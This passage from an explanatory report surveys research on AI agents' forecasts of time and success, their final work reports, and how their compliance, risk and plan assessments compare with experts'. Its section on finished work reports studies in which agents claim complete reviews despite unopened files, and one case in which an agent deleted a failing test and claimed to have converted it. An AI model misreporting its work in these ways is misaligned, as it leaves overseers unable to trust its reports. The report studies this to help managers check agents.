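forecast time / actual time = (forecast tokens / actual tokens) × (actual speed / assumed speed)

Suppose an agent will write 20,000 tokens at 100 per second, which takes 200 seconds. If it expects to write 10,000 tokens at 20 per second, it will forecast 500 seconds. It has then predicted half the true number of tokens but 2.5 times the true time.

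GPT-5 fits this pattern, since it underestimated its token use in Bai and colleagues' experiment and overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's. But the tasks were very different, and neither group asked for both forecasts about the same run. The explanation also applies to only part of BAGEN, because a model's speed doesn't affect a simulated firm's spending or storage space.

Garikaparthi suggests that models assume the wrong speed because they have read about how long people take but have no experience of their own pace. They do make some allowance for the difference. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko changed only whether the question was about the model's own time or a skilled human professional's. Fable 5's estimates for the professional were about four times its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times. For one large programming job, Fable predicted 480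 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person. The models may start from human durations and adjust them too little.

Asking about remaining rather than total effort explains little of the difference between the results of BAGEN and AgentTime. In a pilot for BAGEN, Lin and colleagues asked models before the first step to predict the total number of tokens they would use, which is closer to the question in AgentTime. All five models still guessed too low more often than too high, on both the puzzles and the search questions.

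Task length probably matters more. A model that guesses much the same time for every task will overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. OLMo3-7B predicted 1.79 times its actual time on easy tasks and 0.39 times on very hard ones. In AgentTime the pattern was much weaker. Fable's forecasts grew roughly as actual runtime to the power of 0.89, so its overestimate shrank slowly as tasks got longer. If that trend continued, the overestimate would disappear for tasks about 11 times as long as Fable's typical one. Astra's fitted exponent was 1.12, which would make its overestimates grow with task length. A manager therefore cannot assume that a forecast for a week of work will be too high just because forecasts for ten-minute tasks were.

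The two studies also record the end of a task differently. AgentTime measures time until the agent stops, whether or not the work is correct. If an agent forecasts two hours for moving a database but stops after 40 minutes with a third of the tables not moved, its forecast looks far too long, though two hours might have been right for the complete job. In BAGEN, by contrast, a failing run can use up its whole budget, so a forecast that assumed success will look too low.

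This could account for a good part of the disagreement. In another preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes no matter how hard the program was, and averaged 82.0% on hidden tests. Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and averaged 96.8%. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare forecasts with the time needed to finish the work correctly, and count the runs that never reach that point. The thesis study had a clearer endpoint, the student's submission of the thesis.

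Model age does not explain the disagreement, because both the older GPT-4o and the newer Astra overestimated time. But no model took both main tests, so differences between particular models may still contribute to the disagreement.

### The chance of success

Predictions of success are more consistently optimistic. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model's average prediction was higher than its actual success rate, though the gap narrowed with each more capable Claude model. The models were optimistic even though the prompt had warned that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake", just as the students were still optimistic when they knew that someone would check their predictions.

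In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. An accepted job paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one, so a job was worth taking only if the chance of success was above 50%. The model saw the result of an accepted job before the next offer. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that the true success rate was 50%. All the models predicted a higher rate, even on the ninth offer. Most of their decisions made sense given their predictions, but they accepted too many bad jobs because the predictions were too high. Some models, especially the Claude Sonnet ones, became more selective after failures and earned more. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost no profit.

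In the third experiment, ten models worked on longer software repairs and made a new prediction after every action. All ten were too optimistic, and the Sonnet models became more so as they worked.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for harder repairs. Three models attempted 100 tasks. At five points, new agents running on the same models estimated the chance of success. The table shows how far their average estimates were above or below the actual success rate, in percentage points.

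| Model | Actual success | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +32 | +28 | +12 | +39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +65 | +58 | +45 | +55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +31 | +10 | −10 | +34 |

Before starting work, Gemini put its chance of success at 99% on average, but it solved 22 of the 100 tasks. The only pessimistic figure in the table is for Claude three-quarters of the way through. It did not reflect better judgment, because Claude's estimates fell slightly more on tasks that it went on to solve than on those it failed. The agents' estimates went back up once they saw a finished repair. For one repair that failed, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. Another agent saw the completed code, found its logic sound and gave 82%.

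Forecasts are more likely to be too optimistic when tasks are hard. A forecaster who always answered 50% would have been too optimistic by 15 to 28 points on these tasks, and too pessimistic on tasks that agents usually solve. But every model's average estimate was above 60% both before and after the work, so difficulty explains only part of the error.

The estimators in this study were in some ways observers, since each new agent assessed another agent's work. Unlike Buehler and colleagues' human observers, they were not cautious. They also did not consistently favor their own model's work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own repairs an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's repairs 91% and its own 72%, and all four averages were too high.

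Opus 5 is the one exception among newer models, because it usually underrates its own work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their own finished programs from 0 to 100 and compared those scores with the results of hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average, and Sol also rated itself too highly. Opus 5's underestimates were typically more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86 on two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. However, its programs scored so well that it had little room to overrate them. On one very large program that went badly, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70, while the true scores were 7 and 14.5 respectively.

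### Reports on finished work

An agent usually ends its work with a summary of what it did, and a busy manager may read only that. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 agents review collections of code or documents, then compared each agent's final report with the record of its actions.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one of the files it had to review unopened. About four in five of those incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs, ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Agents also missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs where they opened every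 file.

An audit involves the same kind of reading. Suppose a manager uploads 40 policies, and the agent reads 30, lists the gaps in those and describes the review as complete. The manager will assume the other ten are fine, so the assessment understates the firm's risk even if the agent judged all 30 correctly. This error is easier to fix than a biased probability, because the manager can check the log to see which files the agent opened.

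*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false claims in coding agents' reports and finds that 69.3% of them overstate the success of the task. This is a share of the false claims, so it doesn't show how often agents make them. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had put them in the wrong place, so the user's request was still open. In another, an agent reported that all tasks were complete after its database repair passed two tests, but the tests did not cover tables that had already been partly converted. Such reports could be honest mistakes, since passing tests is evidence of success.

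Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, checked final reports against the record of the work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. Part of this difference comes from the method, because a record can easily disprove "I ran the final version" but can rarely disprove "some of this may be unfinished". Even so, a manager has more reason to check a report of success than one of failure.

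Serious false claims seem to be much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

Zhang's 2% includes only severe cases across ordinary coding sessions, while the rate of more than half in the file-review test includes any report that hid an unread file, in jobs with many files to read. Reviewing hundreds of pages of company policies is more like the jobs in that test, so 2% is probably too low an estimate of how often an agent's final report on them will be misleading.

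## Compliance assessments compared with experts' judgments

An agent that opens every file still has to judge whether the contents meet a requirement. Researchers usually test this judgment by comparing models' verdicts with those of lawyers, bankers or other specialists. Some models are more lenient than the specialists, others are stricter, and the same model can be either depending on the task.

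### Ten models rate AI systems against the law

Marino and colleagues built AIReg-Bench from invented technical documentation because companies publish almost none of their own. They had GPT-4.1 mini describe high-risk AI systems for eight purposes, including hiring, exam proctoring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. The model then outlined how each system might breach one of five articles of the EU AI Act, which cover risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote 120 excerpts of the documentation a company might give an assessor. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts toward compliance and the rest toward violations.

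The six annotators were law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten models then rated the same excerpts with nearly the same instructions, but only the annotators could consult outside sources. The table compares each model's ratings with the annotators' median.

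| Model | Average signed difference | Rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | +0.742 | 54.2% | 44.2% | 1.7% |
| Grok 3 mini | +0.492 | 42.5% | 53.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | +0.458 | 42.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 3 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
| Grok 4 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 58.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 57.5% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.108 | 22.5% | 41.7% | 35.8% |
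| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| o3 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 38.3% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.225 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |

Five models were more lenient than the experts, by an average of 0.44 points, and five were stricter, by an average of 0.15 points. Almost all of o3 mini's error was leniency, since its absolute error was 0.775 and its signed error was 0.742. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an absolute error of 0.625, but its high and low ratings mostly canceled out. GPT-5's difference adds up to only 8 points over 120 excerpts, which could easily be chance.

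The rating scale may also make models look slightly too strict. The annotators gave a 5 in 111 of their 360 ratings and a 1 in only 56. A model can only err downward on a 5 and upward on a 1, so random mistakes will lower its average more often than they raise it. A model that gave a 3 every time would fall about 0.19 points below the annotators' average, which is close to the result for o3. The small negative differences are therefore weak evidence that models tend to be too strict.

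### What the annotators' disagreement changes

As explained in the first section, the annotators disagreed too much for a small difference from their median to mean much. Removing the two who leaned most strongly in opposite directions would have raised agreement from 0.651 to 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept both annotators' ratings to avoid excluding data after seeing the results.

Comparisons between models are more reliable because all ten rated the same excerpts. On average, o3 mini's ratings were 0.97 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, a difference that doesn't depend on what the correct ratings were. If the experts' medians were 0.26 points too strict, o3 mini would still be 0.48 points too lenient on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would be too strict by about the same amount. o3 mini would be unbiased only if the experts' medians were too strict by about three-quarters of a point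 on average.

### Leniency and overlooked violations

Less capable models may be more lenient because they overlook violations. The excerpts describe each system from the point of view of a company trying to show that it complies, so a reader who misses the violation sees only a favorable account. In the four closest comparisons in AIReg-Bench, the newer or larger model was stricter: o3 was stricter than o3 mini, GPT-5 than GPT-4o, Grok 4 than Grok 3 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro than Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's leniency also rose from 0.458 to 0.583 when Marino and colleagues withheld the text of the law.

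A model's skill doesn't fully explain how lenient it is. Marino and colleagues also tested two models with extra training on legal text, Saul-7B and Saul-54B. Both agreed with the experts less than any of the ten general models did, and both were lenient, Saul-7B by 0.550 points and Saul-54B by 0.792. Saul-54B was more lenient even though it agreed with the experts much better than Saul-7B did.

There appear to be no published AIReg-Bench results for models newer than these, which all date from 2025 or earlier. If leniency comes mainly from overlooked violations, it should have shrunk as models improved. (Asking for harsh scores also reduced GPT-4o's leniency, at a cost that the section on prompts describes.)

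A more recent benchmark, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), tests knowledge of the AI Act rather than judgment about a company. The best systems scored around 90%, and the worst of the five competing systems scored about 30 points lower. Only two of the five beat both general-purpose systems in both test modes. Even the weaker systems generally sounded highly professional, so a manager could not have told from the tone which answers to trust.

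### Grading other people's analysis

Several studies suggest that a model checking another model's report will be too generous. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compared the scores that five models and 26 payment-industry experts gave to assessments of merchant risk. The models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest model in AIReg-Bench, scored its own work 1.14 points higher than the experts did, and Grok 4 scored its own 1.03 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked harsh toward itself compared with the other models, but its scores were closer to the experts'.

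In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which used a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, GPT-4o also scored more generously than the experts, giving every model's written answer a higher score than the official committee did. It gave 85 points to the Polish model Bielik and 90 to Claude, although Bielik's answer was much worse. GPT-4o and the committee gave similar scores for style and language, but the committee's comments identified many legal and logical weaknesses that GPT-4o had largely overlooked. This fits the idea that models are lenient because they fail to notice problems.

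The bias can be small. In *EADC* (2026), a model grading 36 responses to a legal compliance test scored them an average of only 0.0264 higher than a human did. The root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a disagreement in either direction, was 0.0975. The sample is too small to show that this grader would do as well on other work, but it is evidence against a general rule that model graders are lenient.

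### Saudi privacy policies

Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026), in *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, compared GPT-5's answers with their own on four questions about the privacy policies of 91 online shops in Saudi Arabia. The questions were whether each policy stated how long the shop keeps personal data, whether customers can have it destroyed, whether they can get a copy, and how they can complain. GPT-5's answers matched the researchers' in 298 of 364 cases, or 82%.

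GPT-5 was stricter than Alashwali and Alhuzali in 40 of the 66 disagreements and more permissive in 20. They attributed four of the other six to their own mistakes and two to the model's.

That result depends on the wording of one question. Saudi law entitles people to a copy of their data "in a readable and clear format," and the question included those words. In 31 cases, a policy promised a copy but didn't mention the format, and the researchers answered "yes" while GPT-5 did not. Without those cases, the result reverses, with GPT-5 stricter than the researchers 9 times and more permissive 20 times. GPT-5's literal reading isn't obviously wrong, since the phrase comes from the law.

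GPT-5 seems to have given half of the permissive answers because it confused Saudi law with other privacy laws, especially the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a right of access includes a right to a copy. Saudi law treats them as separate rights, but GPT-5 accepted a promise of access as a promise of a copy. A manager whose firm operates under a less familiar law could get a favorable answer for the same reason. In three other cases, GPT-5 gave partial credit to a policy that consisted only of headings, because the headings contained the right keywords.

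GPT-5 also found statements that the researchers had missed, one in a 5,930-word policy and another in a policy divided among 26 expandable menus. In one case, the researchers had recorded a right to have data deleted, but GPT-5's assessment showed that it applied only to customers who disagreed with changes to the policy.

### Loan files at an Austrian bank

Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on real files from Erste Bank. The model turned the bank's lending policy into 36 rules and checked 11 corporate loan applications against each one. Of the 396 verdicts, 290 were "compliant," 41 were policy exceptions (departures from policy that the bank may allow but must document), and 38 were "non-compliant." The model marked 25 others as missing information and two as needing human review.

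The model flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew of in these files. In one of the other two cases, the model identified the exception but answered "compliant" because the application had already disclosed it. The other was a real oversight. The application lacked covenants, which are conditions a borrower must meet, such as a minimum financial ratio. The model did not flag the gap because covenants from an earlier loan appeared at the end of the file, and it could not determine which loan they belonged to.

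The model also found problems that the bank's reviewers had overlooked, including missing collateral, an incomplete financial analysis and an environmental risk form that nobody had filled in. Some of its other warnings were wrong, and Voboril concludes that the model tends to flag too much rather than too little.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited. An expert examined only selected findings, so the number of false alarms is unknown. People had already noticed the 13 known exceptions, so finding 11 of them doesn't show how many unnoticed problems remain among the 290 "compliant" verdicts.

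### Forty-seven missed gaps

*ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a larger trial, which ran for four months at a financial institution. A system read changes in financial regulation and compared them with the institution's policies, while staff continued their usual manual checks. The system processed 9,847 updates and flagged 1,243 possible gaps, of which analysts confirmed 1,127. The manual checks caught 47 gaps that the system had missed.

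| Severity | Missed gaps |
|---|---|
| Critical | 3 |
| Major | 11 |
| Moderate | 19 |
| Minor | 14 |

By these figures, the system found 1,127 of the 1,174 known gaps, a recall of 96.0%. Its 116 unconfirmed warnings outnumber its 47 known misses, so by count it made the institution look slightly less compliant than it was. Three critical misses could still do more harm than all 116 of those warnings. Finding many of the missed gaps required following a chain of amendments to the Basel III banking rules, or recognizing obligations that the European rules for investment firms imply but don't state.

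The recall figure counts only gaps that either the system or the staff found. Guo and colleagues calculate that recall would still be 95.6% if the manual process caught only 90% of gaps, but this assumes that the system and the staff miss gaps independently. A requirement behind three layers of cross-references is hard for both. If both had missed the same 100 gaps, recall would be 88%. With more than 69 such gaps, the system's misses would outnumber its false alarms, so it would understate the number of gaps instead of overstating it.

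The checks may not have been fully independent. Early in the trial, 34% of analysts accepted the system's output without verifying it, which could make its warnings look more accurate than they were. That share later fell to 12%.

### How a threshold sets the direction

A model is rarely certain whether a firm meets a requirement, but it has to either list the requirement as a gap or leave it out. Suppose a model estimates the probability of a gap for each requirement in the first section's hypothetical audit, where the firm fails 8 of 20. The table shows what the manager would see if the model reported every requirement with a probability above a given threshold.

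| Report a gap if its probability exceeds | Gaps reported | Real gaps missed | False alarms | Readiness | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 80% | +20 points |
| 50% | 8 | 2 | 2 | 60% | 0 |
| 20% | 14 | 0 | 6 | 30% | −30 points |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row, but changing only the threshold moves the assessment from too favorable to much too harsh. A lenient or strict list therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are biased.

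The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability of a gap, *M* the cost of missing one and *F* the cost of a false alarm, reporting it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a gap is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the model should report anything with more than a 10% chance of being a gap. The resulting list would be the best one for the manager even if most of its warnings were wrong.

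Guo and colleagues chose a setting that favors recall for the trial. In tests, switching from their original setting to this one reduced missed obligations from about 2.1 to 0.7 per 100 pages but increased false alarms from 1.3 to 3.7 a day. For policies that failed a requirement completely, recall rose from 79.8% to 91.2% and precision fell from 83.2% to 72.8%. This trade-off is expected, but it doesn't match their description of the system, which flags a gap when the similarity between a requirement and the closest company policy falls below a threshold. They lowered that threshold from 0.6 to 0.45, which should have produced fewer warnings.

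Later steps can also change the balance between false positives and missed gaps. The system in *ComplianceAtlas* reads a company's questionnaire answers and lists the gaps. A final step removes a gap if another answer clearly confirms that the company has the control listed as missing. In preliminary tests, this reduced false positives from 69% to 12%. At its most aggressive settings, however, the step also deleted real gaps, which lowered recall from 100% to 71%.

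The same study shows that GPT-4o is not always lenient. When it had to name specific types of gap, its precision of 0.453 and recall of 0.649 correspond to 53 reported gaps, 24 of which matched the 37 that experts had identified. Some errors count twice, because a real gap with the wrong label is both a miss and a false alarm, but this does not explain why GPT-4o listed 16 more gaps than the experts did. Its instructions included a catalog of gap types, which may have encouraged it to look for matches. The result could also reflect the particular cases, since the study covered only 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems.

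### When facts are missing

An assessment also needs a rule for what to do when the documents don't settle the question. In *ContextLens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each relevant legal provision applied to a case, rather than whether the case was legal, and allowed "not sure" as an answer. Fixed rules then turned the answers into a verdict. The models reported missing facts in nearly every case, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found an average of 7.5 unresolved points per GDPR case.

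One of the rules reflects the GDPR's requirement of a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for processing personal data. If the model finds no basis, the verdict is "prohibited." In one case, Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and told its users. Gemini answered that the description did not show consent and that it was not sure about a contract, so the verdict was "prohibited." The answer key said "permitted," though Li, Chen and colleagues concede that the update may be illegal.

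Accuracy on the GDPR cases was lower than when the models were asked directly for a verdict, falling from 92.0% to 83.1% for Gemini and from 87.6% to 81.9% for GPT-5. The next table breaks down the errors. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, assuming every answer was either "permitted" or "prohibited."

| Model and method | Wrongly prohibited, of 150 | Wrongly permitted, of 478 |
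|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, asked directly | 18 | 60 |
| GPT-5, with rules | 56 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 22 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with rules | 52 | 54 |

With the rules, GPT-5 prohibited three times as many legal cases but allowed about as many illegal ones as before. A strict default would explain the extra prohibitions, but it should also have reduced the number of illegal cases allowed. Both kinds of error roughly doubled for Gemini, so the default explains only part of the decline. On AI Act cases, where the method followed an official-style questionnaire, the rules instead raised accuracy by 9 points for Gemini and 11.5 for GPT-5.

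Other systems treat missing information differently. The procedure in *ComplianceAtlas* skips unanswered questions, so a company that leaves a question blank can look better than one that admits a problem. Voboril's loan checker had a separate verdict for missing information, so it didn't have to guess whether a requirement was met. If a system reports only "pass" or "fail", a manager should find out which one it gives when the documents don't mention a requirement.

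### Documents and practice

A model's assessment can agree with the experts' and still be wrong if both relied on the same misleading documents. The documentation in AIReg-Bench does not describe real systems. Marino and colleagues note that real assessors may also inspect source code and interview staff, and that companies could tailor their documents to get a better rating from a model.

Documents written to demonstrate compliance are weak evidence because non-compliant firms write them too. Suppose that 60% of firms test their backups. A policy promising regular tests exists at 95% of the firms that run them and at 80% of those that don't. After reading such a policy, the chance that the firm really tests its backups is

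0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 64%

The promise raises the probability by only 4 percentage points. If the policy doesn't mention tests, the probability falls to 27%, so under these assumptions leaving tests out is much stronger evidence than promising them. A model that treats every written promise as proof will be too favorable, even if it interprets each sentence correctly.

Alashwali and Alhuzali make the same distinction. Their study measured what the shops' policies declared, not what the shops did with the data. One policy appeared as an empty page in a browser, although its text was in the page's code. A model reading the code would have counted the policy as present, even though customers could not see it.

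Honest documents also become outdated. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) found 47 statements in a software project's documentation that were no longer true. A reader could detect them by comparing the documentation with the project's files and history. A company assessment that uses only policies lacks this check, and a policy that staff stopped following last year reads the same as one they still follow.

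Some researchers examine working systems instead. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) tests whether models can find violations in the code of real apps and connect them to specific articles of law. It reports that strong models can do well at one of these tasks and poorly at the other. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) compares small models with human reviewers on the files that developers use to automate software work. The best model found only 49% of the checklist items that the reviewers had marked "no." When models answered "yes," they were right at most 32% of the time.

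None of these studies compares a model's assessment with the result of a later formal audit. The loan files and the financial institution's trial come closest, because they involve real organizations and problems that staff confirmed.

Planted errors provide a more certain answer key, though a more artificial one. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro had to find 180 planted errors in 60 documents. It found 50% when it received one document at a time and 60% in small batches, a difference that could be due to chance. In large batches it found 2.8%, and it listed errors that were not in the documents, such as a "telepathic squirrel," instead of reporting that it had failed to process them.

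In the runs that Gemini completed, it caught 75% of absurd insertions but only half of the statements whose meaning had been reversed. Reversed statements are closer to a real compliance gap, such as a policy that lets staff share passwords when the standard forbids it. A manager with 40 policies to check would probably learn more by submitting a few at a time and checking every reported gap against the original text, although that check can't reveal gaps the model missed.

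## Reviews of project plans, risk lists and finished work

Unlike a compliance assessor, someone reviewing a project plan has no list of requirements to work from and has to think of what could go wrong. A review can therefore be accurate in everything it mentions and still leave out the problem that causes the project to fail.

### Thirty-two plans for eight physics projects

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had scientists and models score the same plans. Experts devised eight research projects, such as a search for galaxies whose central black holes are fading or brightening. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan with at most five steps, each with an estimated completion time. Mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote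 one too. Four faculty members and senior postdocs scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 on four aspects, without knowing who had written them. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, did the same.

The scientists rated the human plans 3.52 on average and the AI plans 3.51. The two models also rated the human plans about 3.5, but rated the AI plans about 4.4. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows how far the models' average was above or below the scientists'.

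| Aspect | Plans by people | Plans by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Methods | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Resources and tools | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | −0.1 | +0.6 |

The models were lenient only toward AI-written plans. Both gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores, so they did not favor their own developer's model. A manager who drafts a plan with one assistant and asks another to review it may therefore get a flattering score.

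The scientists gave the AI plans their lowest marks for feasibility, timeline and risk, and their comments mentioned unrealistic timelines. The models detected similar weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues asked who had written each plan, both models answered correctly for all 32, citing round numbers of months and a boilerplate risk-management step among the signs of AI authorship. They still gave the AI plans high scores. In a further test, asking for the scores before the author made no difference. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but these results suggest that a reviewer can detect a weakness and still give it too little weight.

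The study does not show which difficulties the models missed, because the rubric combines feasibility, timeline and risk into a single mark. It also compares opinions of the plans, not how the projects turned out. With eight projects and four scientists who often disagreed, the one-point difference is only a rough estimate.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found a smaller preference of the same kind in reviews of research papers. Model reviewers scored model-written papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than matched papers by people. Human annotators compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the model-written one in 33.3%.

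### Higher scores for weak work

Models are often lenient toward human authors when they review research papers, too. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that models gave papers higher ratings than human reviewers did, and that the difference was smaller for papers the humans rated highly. Most of the models' ratings fell between 5 and 8.

Part of that pattern could be a statistical artifact. A paper with a very low average rating was often unlucky in its reviewers, so new ratings would tend to be higher whoever gave them. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) avoided this by using one human review to sort papers by quality and the remaining human reviews for the comparison. Reviews written entirely by models still had higher scores at every quality level, and those scores barely rose as quality improved.

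A reviewer that gives every plan about a 7 is most lenient toward the weakest plans, so their managers get the most misleading reviews. A plan that deserves a 3 gains four points, while one that deserves a 6 gains only one.

Language models can also word their reviews favorably. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, 21 of 50 by Qwen, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by people. Counting phrases is a crude measure of tone, but the models differed widely on it.

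*Prestige over merit* (2025) cites earlier research that found a bias against papers that disclose their limitations. If the same bias affects reviews of company plans, a manager who describes a plan's weak points could get a worse score than one who hides them.

No published study appears to test whether models score business plans higher or lower than experts do. The nearest equivalent is a 2023 test on construction risk plans. In *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024) had 16 Finnish construction professionals and GPT-4 write risk plans for renovating a health center in Helsinki. On a scale from 1 to 10, human reviewers gave the professionals' plans an average of 5.7, while GPT-4 gave them 7.6. The reviewers gave GPT-4's own plan 8.6, and GPT-4 gave it 9.0. This is a single set of ratings from an old model, but GPT-4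 was clearly more lenient than the human reviewers toward the professionals' plans, not just toward its own.

### How many known risks models find

Testing for omissions requires a list of what the model should have found. Deliberately insecure applications built for security training come with such a list. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used an application that imitates a bank and has 63 known vulnerabilities. They compared Microsoft's conventional tool for listing security threats with their own, which runs on GPT-5.

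| Tool and input | Vulnerabilities covered | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 tool, diagram only | 46 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 tool, some documentation | 54 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 tool, more documentation | 52 | 82.5% |
| The two previous lists combined | 58 | 92.1% |

The combined list still missed 5 vulnerabilities. If the misses in the two lists had been independent, fewer than two would have been missing from both (9 × 11 / 63 = 1.6). Asking again helps, but the second list tends to miss some of the same things as the first.

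These recall figures come from lenient scoring. Adamov and colleagues did not penalize threats that matched no known vulnerability, and they counted a vulnerability as covered if any listed threat described a condition that would make it exploitable. A broad warning could therefore count as covering a specific flaw.

Comparisons with experts' lists have been less favorable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat lists from six LLM-based tools with lists by novices and experts, for two systems that use biometric login. The tools performed poorly overall and were especially weak at finding the threats that experts had identified. This study and the previous one used different models and systems, so they do not show whether experts' lists are harder to match.

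Other tests suggest that models tend to overlook hazards that nobody can see and can miss what follows from an initial problem. When *RECALL-MM* (2025) compared a model's predictions of product hazards with actual recalls, the model scored 0.93 for choking but only 0.32 for poisoning. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), models often identified the first threat from an attack on a 5G network but not the further threats it made possible.

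Models can also miss small warning signs that matter only in combination. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five mostly older models readings from safety sensors. The models almost always recognized a reading above its limit, but they gave no early warning when several readings were high and each was still within its limit. A model might likewise miss the danger in a plan whose budget, staffing and schedule are each barely acceptable.

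### How serious the risks look

A model can find a risk and still underrate it. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) invented a supplier's answers to 18 security questions. The answers were mostly favorable, as real suppliers' answers tend to be. Five models and 50 technology professionals rated the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high).

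| Supplier's answer | Professionals | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| About 98% of hardware is in the inventory | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Secure settings are standard on all systems | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 85% of software is in an inventory updated by hand | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Staff have security training once a year | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| All 18 answers | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Senior staff and specialists rated the risk slightly higher than the whole group did, at 3.9. The correlation between the models' average ratings and the professionals' was 0.81, so the models mostly ranked the answers in a similar order but rated nearly all of them as less risky.

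In these examples, the difference was largest when the answer sounded entirely positive. Perhaps the professionals doubted the supplier's claims and the models accepted them.

The rating scale may also explain the difference. Only its ends had labels, so a 2 from a model and a 4 from a person might express the same concern. The professionals' ratings also varied widely, and because ratings can't go below 0, disagreement about small risks pushes the average up. Only 21 of the 50 professionals worked in information security, so the group's ratings are an imperfect standard for judging the models' ratings.

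Car safety engineers use a stricter scale. They rate how often a dangerous situation arises, how badly it could hurt someone and how easily the driver could prevent harm. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a safety class, from "QM," which requires no special safety measures, up to D. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine models on industrial cases of unexpected acceleration that certified engineers had already rated.

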